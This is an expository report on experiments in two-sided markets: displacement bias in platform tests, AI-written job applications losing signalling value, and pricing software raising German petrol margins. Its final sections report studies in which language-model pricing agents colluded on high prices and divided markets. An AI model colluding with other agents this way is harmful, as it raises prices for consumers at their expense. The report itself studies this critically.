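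Showing the new photographs to a random half of visitors gives this answer exactly, because visitors don't affect each other's choices. Giving the new photographs to a random half of listings overstates the effect. Each visitor then chooses between old-photograph listings with a total weight of 0.5, new-photograph listings with a total weight of 1, and leaving, with a weight of 1. The visitor therefore books an old-photograph listing 20% of the time and a new-photograph listing 40% of the time. Scaled up from half of the listings to all of them, these figures become 40% and 80%, so the estimated effect is 40 points, which is 2.4 times the true effect.

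Now suppose listings are scarce and someone books each one as soon as it becomes free. Better photographs can't raise the number of bookings, so the total effect is zero. Randomising listings shows this correctly, because treated and untreated listings all fill up. If the site randomises visitors instead, those who see the new photographs book twice as readily and take two thirds of the places, which looks like a large benefit. The hundred applicants competing for 20 jobs were in the same position. (Even the listing test has a weakness here. Its error shrinks towards zero, but so does the true effect, and the error can stay large in proportion.)

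Most markets lie between these extremes, and in those markets both tests are biased. Johari and colleagues therefore study two-sided randomisation, which randomly treats some visitors and some listings and shows the new photographs only when a treated visitor looks at a treated listing. The table shows the share of each group of visitors who book each kind of listing in the example with scarce customers, when half the visitors and half the listings are treated.

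| | Untreated listings | Treated listings | Any listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated visitors | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Treated visitors | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The first column measures displacement directly. Both groups of visitors see the same old photographs on these listings, so the drop from 25% to 20% must come from the new photographs on the treated listings. Of the 15 points that treated listings gain among treated visitors, five are bookings taken from other listings and ten are new bookings.

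Turning the table into an estimate of the total effect is harder. The simplest method takes the bookings between treated visitors and treated listings, scales them up to a full market (80%), and subtracts the scaled-up figure for all other pairs (46.7%). The result, 33.3 points, is still twice the true effect. Johari and colleagues propose better versions that subtract the measured displacement, with weights that depend on how scarce each side is. In their simulations, the least biased versions were also the noisiest. The best version was less biased than cluster randomisation when customers chose freely across the whole market, but more biased when each type of customer strongly preferred one type of listing.

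Two-sided randomisation requires a feature that the site can switch on for one buyer–seller pair and off for another, such as photographs or badges. It doesn't work for a price-setting tool, which a seller either has or lacks, or for a new search algorithm, which changes everything a buyer sees.

In *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026) keep the two-sided design but compare all bookings of treated listings with all bookings of untreated listings, regardless of which visitors made them. In the photograph example, treated listings get bookings from 32.5% of all visitors and untreated ones from 22.5%. Doubling these figures gives 65% and 45%, a difference of 20 points, which is close to the true effect of 16.7. The estimator had the lowest bias in 35 of 40 simulated markets. Its median error was 20.5% of the true effect, compared with 117% for the simplest two-sided estimate,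 141% for randomising customers and 151% for randomising listings.

The good result in the photograph example is partly luck. Untreated visitors see no difference between the two kinds of listing, so they add nothing to the gap. The estimate is therefore the 40 points from the listing test multiplied by the share of visitors treated. If the site treated a fifth of visitors instead of half, the estimate would be 8 points, less than half the true effect. Chawla and Syrgkanis find that the bias is smallest when about half of each side is treated, although their ranking of the estimators was much the same at 20%.

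Chawla and Syrgkanis prove that for small positive effects, in a market where customers arrive as fast as listings become free, their estimate is too low and the simplest two-sided estimate is too high. A company in that situation could calculate both and know that the true effect lies between them. The photograph example does not meet these conditions, and both estimates are too high in that case. They did not study variance or use data from a real platform, so it is too early to say how well the method works in practice.

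Companies that randomise only one side of a marketplace, such as visitors or listings, often choose the larger side because it gives a larger sample. Johari and Murthy (2026) argue in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* that this is usually a mistake. Suppose 100,000 visitors make 900 bookings among 1,000 listings. If each outcome were independent, the estimated change in total bookings would have a standard error of about 60 if the company randomised visitors and about 19 if it randomised listings. The extra visitors add little information because more than 99% of visitors book nothing.

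Johari and Murthy prove something more limited than this example suggests. As a market becomes more lopsided, the bias from randomising the scarce side becomes negligible relative to the largest effect the market could have, while the bias from randomising the plentiful side generally does not. The variance from randomising the scarce side shrinks at least as fast as that from randomising the plentiful side. When customers are the scarce side, the proof also requires that they don't all want the same few listings. Their results don't establish what to do when the two sides are about equal.

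The Airbnb experiment, which randomised listings, loosely fits this theory. Interference made up 29% of the individual-level estimate in areas where guests were scarce and 12% where listings were scarce, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Putting a price on displacement

Some methods keep the experiment's design and correct the estimate afterwards by subtracting the value of what each treated unit takes from others. Suppose a taxi platform has one free driver. A new feature leads someone to request a $10 trip, and the driver takes it instead of another rider's $8 trip. An ordinary test would measure a gain of $10. But with one more driver, the platform could have served the $8 trip too, so the value of an extra driver, called the shadow price, is $8. Subtracting it gives the true gain of $2.

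A platform that matches buyers and sellers itself can get shadow prices from its own matching calculation. Bright, Delarue and Lobel built an estimator on this idea. Chawla and Syrgkanis report that the three proved it correct to first order, meaning for small changes, and less biased than the standard comparison. The estimator would not suit Airbnb, where guests choose for themselves and no central calculation produces shadow prices.

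In other markets, an actual price rations goods. When a treatment makes some people want more of a good, the price rises for everyone, and an ordinary comparison misses this as it misses a higher admission cutoff. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers recount how Wager and Xu (2021) and Munro, Wager and Xu (2025) used extra random variation in prices to measure such spillovers. If people affect each other only through the price, the analyst needs to know how much the treatment changes the price and how much that change affects the average outcome. Random price differences help to estimate the effect on the outcome.

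Arkhangelsky and Rutgers' own method relies on the market's allocation rule instead of random prices. It gives each participant an adjusted outcome, which is the participant's own outcome plus the effect of their participation on everyone else. Suppose a university place raises one student's later earnings by $10,000 a year, and the student who just misses out as a result would have gained $7,000. The place then counts for $3,000. The effect of a small reform is

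effect = E[Ψ × s],

where Ψ is a person's adjusted outcome and s is positive for the kinds of people whose number the reform increases and negative for those whose number it reduces. For the hundred job applicants, whose gains and losses cancel, the formula gives zero.

The hard part is estimating what the student who just misses out would have gained. Studies that compare applicants just above and below an admission cutoff already do this, as do studies of admission lotteries. The method leaves out other kinds of spillover, such as students learning from their classmates, and it assumes the analyst sees everyone's full application.

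### Algorithms that learn from the same data

Interference can occur even when nothing is scarce. Many companies test a new recommendation algorithm on some users while the old one serves the rest, and train both on everyone's clicks. Li and colleagues describe a field experiment on a large platform where the new algorithm recommended more recent content. Users of the old algorithm also began to consume more recent content, because their algorithm was learning from the behaviour of users on the new one. The experimenters randomly assigned whole countries to each algorithm, which makes it unlikely that people were copying their friends.

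This kind of interference can make the worse algorithm look better. A recommendation algorithm has to divide its choices between items that have done well so far and items with little data. Suppose readers click on one article 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. A greedy algorithm shows each article once and then always picks the one with the higher click rate so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, the first reader ignores the better article and the second clicks on the worse one. The algorithm then shows the worse article forever. On average, it therefore gets at least two fewer clicks per 100 views than it would by always showing the better article, however long it runs.

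Now suppose the greedy algorithm shares data with one that keeps trying both articles. The second algorithm's data soon shows which article is better, and the greedy one benefits without using any of its own views for trials. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the A/B test. If the company then uses it for everyone, no algorithm is left to try both articles, and the greedy one gets stuck again.

Li and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs for several standard algorithms. Over T rounds, the true difference in performance grows in proportion to T, while the measured difference has the wrong sign and grows only with the logarithm of T. If one algorithm performs worse because it explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly. Keeping the two groups' data separate would remove the problem, but each algorithm would have less data to learn from, and the company would have to train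 and store two sets of models.

Li and colleagues suggest an easier check that uses the gradual roll-out most companies already do. As the company gives the apparent winner to more users, it should track the average result across all users. If that average gets worse, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm.

### When the simple test is good enough

Platforms still mostly randomise individual customers or listings. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) gives two reasons: more elaborate designs produce noisier estimates, and they take more engineering work than many platforms can manage. These designs can also be biased if they are built badly.

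The simple test is often enough if the company only wants to know whether a change helps at all. Johari and colleagues consider changes that make every listing more attractive to every customer. For such changes, randomising the plentiful side overstates the benefit in very lopsided markets, and in their simulations both simple tests overstated it in more balanced ones. A company can therefore treat the result as an upper limit, and drop the feature if even that gain would not cover its cost.

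The simple test can also be better at detecting an effect. In the Airbnb experiment, the individual-level estimate was about 27 standard errors from zero, compared with 23 for the cluster estimate, even though the individual-level estimate used a third as many listings. According to Li and colleagues, Johari and other co-authors showed in 2024 that the biased estimate gives the better statistical test in some markets with limited stock. This doesn't help when a feature only moves bookings from one listing to another. The badge in the first example would easily pass such a test without adding any bookings.

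The size of the effect matters whenever a change has both benefits and drawbacks, as a higher fee does. Suppose a fee increase is profitable for Airbnb if it reduces bookings per listing by less than 0.30, in the paper's scaled units. Based on the cluster estimate of 0.277, the company should raise the fee, but if it relied on the individual-level estimate of 0.345, it would keep the current fee and miss out on the extra profit.

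## AI-written job applications: an advantage that fades as others adopt it

Freelance job sites are marketplaces too, with workers as the sellers. An employer posts a task, dozens of workers apply, and usually one of them gets it. As help with writing applications spreads, its benefit can shrink both through displacement and because employers stop treating a good application as evidence of a good worker.

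### Writing help for half of the newcomers

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, tested writing help on 480,948 people who joined a large online job marketplace in June and July 2021. (Horton consults for the marketplace.) A random half got software that underlined mistakes in their profile, which serves as a CV, and suggested corrections, but did not write any text.

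In their first month, the treated job seekers were 8% more likely to find work than the control group. They didn't apply for more jobs or ask for different pay, so the gain must have come from how employers reacted to their profiles.

The experiment did not test whether these jobs came at other workers' expense. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite the French job-counselling experiment as a reason it matters. They expect little crowding-out, because newcomers compete with established workers, and think it might even be welcome if it helped newcomers get started.

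Newcomers also competed with established workers, so the treated ones probably took few jobs from the control group. This makes the 8% a more trustworthy measure of what a user gained. But other workers could still have lost as much in total as users gained, as happened among the hundred applicants.

### When most applicants have the tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a tool that became available to most of a market at once in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. On 19 April 2023, the job site Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer, which writes a cover letter for a specific job with one click. It was free for workers on membership plans costing $8.95 a month or more, who sent 85% of all applications in the sample. After the launch, about 17% of all applications used the tool, and employers could not see which ones.

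Access to the tool was not random, so Cui and colleagues compared how callbacks, meaning private messages from the employer, changed for workers with and without it. Access raised the chance of a callback by 0.43 percentage points, from a base of 7.02%. Workers in this comparison used the tool for only about 12% of their applications. If the whole gain came from those applications, using the tool would have raised their chance of a callback by 3.56 points, or about half.

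These estimates are shaky. Cui and colleagues describe them as significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level, although the standard errors they print (0.20 and 1.70 points) would make both just significant at 5%. A bigger worry is that OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch. Without a separate adjustment for GPT-4, the estimated effect of access doubles to 0.87 points. The lower figure depends on GPT-4 having finished changing the gap between the two groups within a month. The estimated effect on job offers was too imprecise to be useful.

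The advantage was clear for two months and then tapered off, even though workers with access kept sending more closely tailored letters than workers without it. Employers seem to have stopped rewarding the closer tailoring. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have learned to recognise AI-written letters.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that workers without the tool may have lost callbacks to those who had it. They conclude that their estimate is therefore too low, but as a measure of what users gained it should be too high, because losses among workers without the tool widen the gap between the groups. With 85% of applications coming from workers with access, the error could be large. If the total number of callbacks stayed the same, a gap of 0.43 points would mean that workers with access gained 0.06 points and those without lost 0.37. The data can't show whether this happened,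 because there was no similar market without the tool for comparison.

Across the whole market, tailored letters came to matter less. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job description. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored had a callback rate about 0.65 percentage points higher. Afterwards the difference was about 0.32 points, a fall of 51%. The link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79%. Callbacks became about 5% more closely tied to the site's ranking of workers, which is based on past reviews, but job offers did not.

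The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed task did not visibly change, so there is no sign that the tool created extra work for freelancers as a group. But a stable hiring rate does not show whether employers were still hiring the right people.

### Why a letter loses its value

The standard explanation comes from a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. An application can reveal ability if writing a good one takes able people less effort than it takes others.

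Suppose half of all applicants are good workers and half are weak. An employer can't observe this directly and rewards applicants according to the chance that they are good. An applicant who seems certain to be good gets $10, and one with a 60% chance gets $6. A tailored letter takes $4 worth of a good applicant's time and $12 worth of a weak applicant's, because weak applicants have to work harder to understand the job. Good applicants therefore write letters and weak ones don't, so the employer can tell them apart. A good applicant ends up with $6 after subtracting the $4 of time, and a weak one ends up with nothing.

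Now suppose a tool writes equally good letters for free. If only one applicant has it, a weak user gains $10 and a good user saves $4. If a random share s of applicants have it, letters come from all the good applicants and from a share s of the weak ones. An applicant with a letter is then good with probability 1/(1 + s), so

value of a letter = $10/(1 + s).

A letter is worth $6.67 when half of applicants have the tool and $5 when all of them do. Weak applicants then gain $5 each instead of $10. Good applicants also get $5, which is $1 less than they had before the tool existed. Giving up the tool wouldn't help them, because writing by hand would leave them with $1, and an employer would assume that an applicant without a letter was weak.

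On average, applicants in this example are $2 better off, because half of them no longer spend $4 on writing. This figure excludes any harm from employers hiring the wrong people. The example also assumes that employers know how many applicants have the tool. If they take time to find out, a letter keeps its $10 value at first and loses it later, which could explain why the callback advantage on Freelancer.com lasted about two months.

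Wider use doesn't always make letters less informative. In the example, the tool brings every weak applicant up to the level of the good ones. Cui and colleagues instead model a tool that improves every user's letter by the same amount. When only some applicants use this tool, a good letter is less informative because the employer has to allow for the chance that the tool improved it. If everyone used it, the employer could subtract the same amount from every letter and learn as much as before.

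Their model also allows a rough check on the size of the effect. Using the tool made letters 1.37 standard deviations more tailored. If 17% of letters got this boost at random, the link between tailoring and ability would fall by about a fifth, to 1/(1 + 1.37² × 0.17 × 0.83), or 79%, of its former strength. The measured link between tailoring and callbacks fell by half. Part of the difference may be due to applicants using ChatGPT, which the site can't observe, and part to weaker writers gaining more from the tool. The best writers' letters improved 27% less than the worst writers' in the paper's detailed results, and half as much according to its introduction.

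### Lost information, measured and simulated

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, also used data from Freelancer.com, so their results are not an independent confirmation. But they covered a longer period and checked whether the workers who got hired did the job well. Their sample includes 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description.

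Before ChatGPT came out, a letter that was one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. (Workers in the sample asked for between $30 and $250.) By spring 2024, the figure had fallen to $14.85. Better letters had also predicted which hired workers would finish the job with a five-star rating, but this link disappeared. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters, but among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored worse.

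The later value of $14.85 is still 58% of the earlier one, although Galdin and Silbert's abstract gives the impression that employers stopped paying for tailored letters altogether. Employers also seem to have preferred AI-written applications in 2024. For letters with the same score, using the site's tool improved a worker's chances about as much as a $23 discount. Workers who paid for the tool may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the tool caused the advantage, but it is evidence against the idea that employers had learned to spot and reject AI-written letters.

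Competition also grew, from an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. Employers filled about the same share of jobs, so an application's chance of success fell by 55%. AI may have contributed by making applications quicker to write, but the later sample also had 46% more workers, and the study doesn't separate the causes.

These figures all come from data, but the study's best-known results come from a simulation. In Galdin and Silbert's model, each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter, and effort is easier for workers with more ability. Employers infer ability from the letter and weigh it against the price. The data don't include ability, so Galdin and Silbert estimated it from effort. They estimated how much extra effort improved a worker's chances, then calculated how able each worker would have to be for their effort to be worthwhile.

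They fitted the model only to data from before ChatGPT. Then they simulated the same market with letters that took no effort to write and carried no information, so employers could judge workers only by price and by visible characteristics such as country and reputation.

| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | +14% |
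| Average winning price | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled, excluding abandoned ones | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain from the market | up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

Able workers lose out in the simulation because employers have little else to judge them by. Visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Able workers also tend to need higher pay, so they do badly when workers compete mostly on price. Employers get worse workers but pay less for them, which leaves employers about as well off as before. Workers as a group are worse off, even though writing now takes no effort.

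The simulated changes are probably larger than what had happened by 2024, since letters in the data still had more than half their value. Employers in the model also can't respond by setting tests or trial tasks. On the other hand, the simulation holds the number of applicants fixed, so it leaves out the extra competition. The measure of ability is also unusual because it relies on how workers behave when writing letters, which took them a minute and a half on average. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 19% and 14% figures depend heavily on the model.

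### When writing help makes applications more informative

Wiles and colleagues argue that better writing can help employers. Their "clarity view" is that a well-written profile makes it easier to see what a worker can do. The "signaling view" is that good writing is evidence of ability, so writing help hides the difference between good and weak workers. If so, employers who hired workers who got this help should have been disappointed.

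Employers gave treated and untreated workers similar ratings, including in private, and were just as likely to hire them again, even though treated workers earned 10% more per hour, which should have raised expectations. This is a good test because employers had no reason to distrust good writing at the time, so they would have been fooled if the software had made weak workers look able.

Both sets of results can be right, because the tools did different things. The software in the 2021 experiment corrected a general profile, while the AI Bid Writer produces a letter for a particular job. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers paid for signs that a worker had engaged with the job, but found no clear evidence that they paid for general qualities such as correct grammar and a professional tone. Correcting grammar would therefore have destroyed little information.

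Text from a language model is not always clearer, either. In two field experiments with cover letters, reported in *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues found that language models reduced grammatical errors but made the text harder to read, because they used longer words. Applicants got no more interviews, even though their letters were better overall. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

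Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, give a condition for when AI makes applications more or less informative. In their model, the quality of an application is the sum of the applicant's expertise, effort, a boost from AI that differs between people, and random noise. Everyone makes the same effort in equilibrium, so it tells the employer nothing. Let N be the variance of expertise, B the variance of the boost, E the variance of the noise, and C the covariance between expertise and the boost. The share of the variation in expertise that an employer can infer from the application is then

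(N + C)² / (N × (N + B + E + 2C)).

Without AI, this is N/(N + E). If N and E are both 1, the employer can infer half of the variation. An identical boost for everyone changes nothing, because B and C are both zero. If the boost varies with a variance of 2 but is unrelated to expertise, the share drops to a quarter. AI makes applications more informative in this case only if C exceeds 0.62, which means a correlation of at least 0.44 between expertise and the boost. In other words, experts have to benefit considerably more than others. (In principle, AI could also help if it favoured non-experts so strongly that the worst applicants sent the best letters, but Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely.)

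In the experiment, 343 people wrote cover letters or start-up pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience guessed which writers were experts, knowing which texts ChatGPT had helped with. The boost from ChatGPT was slightly larger for non-experts, although the covariance of −0.012 was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts benefited more, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately from texts written with ChatGPT than from texts written without it.

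*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT increased errors by 4–9%, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. Evaluators' guesses became about 4% more uncertain. Their average squared error rose by about 1%, which is too little to distinguish from chance, and the 9% appears only after taking logarithms. Evaluators were willing to pay about $2 more for an independent check when the writer had used ChatGPT ($39.37 compared with $37.27), so they trusted the texts somewhat less.

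### When proving ability costs more

Applications can also remain fully informative while good applicants end up worse off. Suppose applicants can make their letters as elaborate as they like, and each unit of elaboration costs a good applicant $1 and a weak one $3. To prove they are good, applicants must send a letter that would cost a weak applicant $10 to copy. This takes 3⅓ units and costs a good applicant $3.33. If AI reduces the cost per unit to $0.50 for good applicants and $0.60 for weak ones, the letter has to be five times as elaborate and costs a good applicant $8.33. Good applicants pay more in total because AI cuts their cost per unit by only 50%, compared with 80% for weak applicants.

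Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, proves that this can happen in a fuller model, where companies choose how to design and price the AI tools. The extra effort can outweigh the benefit of easier writing, even though employers still learn exactly who is able. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) likewise finds an equilibrium in which employers can still identify the most able workers, who put in more effort than they did before AI.

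There is no sign of such a race on Freelancer.com, where the average time workers spent on an application fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes. In Vaccari's model, evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, can also help employers tell applicants apart. But a limited amount of it may not restore full information, because some weak applicants may still pass as good ones.

### Testing different shares of applicants

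None of these studies compares similar markets with different shares of AI users. Wiles and colleagues treated half of the newcomers everywhere, and Freelancer.com gave its tool to most of the market on a single day. An experiment that varied the share could separate the two reasons the advantage might fade.

To measure displacement, a site could randomise the share of each job's applicants who are offered the tool. Workers write a new letter for every job, so the site could offer the tool to a worker for one job and withhold it for the next. Some jobs might have no applicants with the tool, others a quarter, half or three quarters. If applicants without the tool get fewer callbacks when more of their rivals have it, the difference is the spillover effect. The Freelancer.com data covered more than 100,000 jobs, with about 50 applications each on average, so a site of this size could measure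 much smaller spillovers than the French experiment, which had 235 areas.

This design would miss the loss of trust in letters. Employers can't see how many applicants for a job have the tool, so they would judge all letters by what they know about the site as a whole. To measure how trust changes, the site would have to vary the share of workers with the tool across separate groups of workers and employers, such as those in different types of work. It would also have to wait long enough for employers to adjust, which would have taken more than two months on Freelancer.com.

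Results at high shares would be especially useful. If AI mostly brings weak applicants up to the level of good ones, letters should become less informative as more people use it. If it improves everyone's letters equally, letters should be least informative at intermediate shares and become more informative again as use becomes universal. The site should also track completed jobs and employers' private ratings, to measure the quality of hires as well as their number.

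This experiment would have been easier to run cleanly in 2021. Applicants who don't have a site's own tool can now use ChatGPT, so no group would be free of AI-written letters. The experiment could still measure the effect of moving from some AI use to more, but not the effect of the first wave of adoption.

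## Pricing software at German petrol stations: the effect appears when rivals adopt too

Freelancers who used a writing tool seem to have gained less once most of their rivals could use it too. With pricing software, users may gain only if their rivals also have it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied software that became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. (A station's margin is its price minus tax and the wholesale cost of the fuel.)

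The software sets pump prices using data such as the station's own prices, its rivals' prices, sales, costs and the weather. One supplier says that 80–90% of station owners keep its default settings. Germany suits this software because stations have had to report price changes to a public authority since 2013. The authority passes the changes on to websites and apps, so each station can see its rivals' prices almost immediately.

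### Working out who had the software

Stations don't disclose what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set prices. According to a summary of the article by two of the four researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), they tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they used a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest break in the station's pattern. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

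This evidence is indirect. A trade magazine reported that software from the Danish company a2i had been available in Germany since that summer, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. An earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), reports that stations with a break in response time took 54 minutes to respond to a rival's price change after the break, down from 64, which is still slow for software. A brand that changed its pricing policy without any new software could produce the same pattern in the data.

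Stations also chose whether to adopt. Adopters were in denser areas and faced more competitors, and they may have had better managers. To separate the effect of adoption from these differences, the researchers needed a factor that made a station more likely to adopt but had no other connection to its margin. They used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, because headquarters often train staff and pay part of the cost of new equipment. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was 6.5 points more likely to adopt.

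The result depends heavily on this step, because a simple comparison without it found that adoption had a negligible effect on margins. The method would also mislead if brands that promoted the software changed something else about their pricing at the same time. Two checks are somewhat reassuring. Using local broadband quality to predict adoption gave similar but larger effects, and using the adoption rate of an unrelated brand showed no effect.

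### One adopter or two

The table shows the 2021 version's estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A "market" here is a postcode. The average margin was about 8.3 cents per litre.

| Type of market | Change in margin (cents per litre) |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | +0.3 (0.5) |
| Two or more stations, effect on each adopter | +0.9 (0.2) |
| Two stations, one adopts (market average) | −0.8 (0.8) |
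| Two stations, both adopt (market average) | +3.2 (1.2) |

The software had no clear effect on the average margin of stations without competitors, which suggests that it raises margins by weakening competition. If it worked by forecasting demand better, those stations should have benefited too. The comparison is imperfect because a station that is alone in its postcode may have a rival just across the boundary, but the results held when the researchers defined markets by distance instead.

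The published article, which uses better markers of adoption and adds markets with three stations, finds the same pattern. According to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted. Reported figures for this joint effect vary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still quotes 28% from a 2020 draft, the 2021 version reports 38%, and MSI (2024) gives 30% in its description of a 2024 talk by Ershov.

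The estimate is imprecise partly because few markets had two adopters. Of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes in the 2021 version, about 780 never had an adopter, 390 had one and only about 100 had two. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of joint adoption on margins runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or from 10% to 66% of the usual margin, so it is much clearer that margins rose than by how much.

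A test on a lone adopter would have missed the effect. The market average of −0.8 cents could in principle combine a gain for the adopter with an offsetting loss for its rival, but the researchers found no significant change in the margins of stations whose rival adopted. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the market average rises by only 0.8 cents. If the rival's margin stayed the same, the adopter would gain 1.6 cents, half of what each station gained when both adopted.

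A larger pilot would not help much if it chose stations at random. Suppose every market has two stations, and the software adds 3.2 cents to both margins if both have it and nothing otherwise. If a share s of stations gets the software, a user's rival also has it with probability s, so

direct effect = 3.2 × s cents,

average change across all stations = 3.2 × s² cents.

In a pilot covering 10% of stations, users would earn 0.32 cents more than non-users, a tenth of the total effect. If every market had three stations and the software raised earnings only if all three adopted it, the measured gain would be 0.03 cents. Unlike vaccination, the software in this example does nothing for non-users, however many others have it. The total effect is larger than the direct effect measured in a pilot because the direct effect grows as more stations adopt.

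The one-agent estimate also predicts adoption poorly. A station that tried the software alone would see no benefit and might cancel it, but it would gain 3.2 cents per litre if its rival already had the software. A market like this can stay at no adoption or settle at full adoption, and a subsidy from headquarters could move it from the first state to the second.

Where both stations adopted the software, prices rose by an estimated 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Overall, the software therefore benefits its users as a group at their customers' expense.

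### Learning to punish price cuts, or just reacting faster

Companies collude tacitly when they keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 11 cents a litre, earning €110. If one cuts its price by a cent and its rival takes a day to react, the station that cut takes 300 litres from the rival and earns €130 that day. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, the station that cut still sells 1,000 litres but earns only €100, so neither station has a reason to cut.

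Pricing software can learn to keep prices high. A program that only looks for the best price today, given what its rival charges, will keep undercutting, but one that experiments and aims for long-run profit can learn that price cuts aren't profitable. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), independent pricing programs learned to keep prices high and to punish rivals that undercut them. This took the equivalent of at least a year, if each simulated round lasts a few minutes.

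Prices can also rise without any learned punishment. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay model sellers whose software changes prices more often than their rivals can and reacts to rivals' prices by a fixed rule. A slow seller has little to gain from a low price, because the fast seller will respond before the slow one can change its price again. All sellers can end up with higher prices even if only one has the faster software. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that this mechanism is in some respects a more serious threat to consumers than collusion, because it is likely to affect most markets where algorithms set prices, while collusion requires special market conditions.

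The German evidence fits learning better than speed alone. Assad and colleagues found no rise in margins where only one station adopted. Where both stations adopted, margins were 0.6 cents higher (standard error 0.4) in the first six months, 1.2 cents (0.6) in the next six, and 3.9 cents (1.8) after that. If speed alone were enough, margins should have risen soon after adoption, and also where only one station adopted. The slow rise also counts against the programs simply being bad at competing, since margins would then have been high from the start and perhaps fallen as the programs improved.

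The stations' behaviour supports the same conclusion. When both had adopted the software, they became 18 percentage points (7) more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with their own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Undercutting, where the usually more expensive station becomes the cheaper one for a day, had happened on about 10% of days before. It fell by an estimated 13 points (7). Because that is more than the starting level, the estimate shows that undercutting became rarer but doesn't measure the fall precisely.

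The timing evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate for the period after the first year has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.4 cents, so the rise over time could be much smaller. The estimate also comes only from markets where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017, since the data stop a year later. And a slow rise doesn't show that the software was learning. Station managers might instead have learned, over a year, to stop cutting prices because simple software matched every cut.

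The researchers also don't know whether rival stations used the same program. If they did, a supplier that collected data from both could coordinate their prices directly. Plaintiffs in more than 20 US lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, of doing this. The distinction matters for competition law because courts have long known how to deal with companies that agree on prices through a third party, but software that learns to collude by itself would be legal in most countries, according to Clark and Ershov.

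A supplier could settle much of this with two-stage randomisation, assigning some two-station towns to have no software, some to have it at one station and some at both. Randomising would remove the doubts about who adopted and why. The trial would need to last well over a year, because a six-month trial in Germany would have found little even where both stations adopted. It would also make drivers in some towns pay more, so a competition authority may prefer to test the software in a simulated market first and check whether it punishes a rival's price cuts.

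### Language models that set prices

Language models might not need a year of practice, since their training data include economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave in markets (Hadfield and Koh, *An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). Hadfield and Koh also describe the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), where language models acting independently in a repeated pricing game settled on prices above the competitive level. The same experiments showed that users' prompts can steer agents towards collusion.

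Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which language models ran companies and chose how much of each of several products to supply. The models had a memory of earlier rounds but could not talk to each other. They still came to specialise in different products, which reduced competition between them.

These experiments show that language models can collude, but give little evidence of how often they would. A simulated market typically has a few sellers who compete repeatedly under fixed rules, and no new companies enter. Real sellers face changing costs, customers with habits, and rivals they may not have noticed. Whether programs learn to collude in simulations depends on when sellers can change prices and what they can see of each other's prices. It may also depend on flaws in how the programs learn. Hadfield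 and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin (2023) in which programs seemed to collude because they had tried too few alternatives. When the researchers forced the programs to explore more, prices moved towards the competitive level.

The German study is partial evidence against the objection that collusion only happens in simulations, but it doesn't involve language models, and it covers a market where a law lets every seller watch every other seller's prices. Online marketplaces are nearly as transparent. *Institutional AI* cites evidence that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon, so a seller's pricing program there may often compete with other programs.

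### When one seller is human

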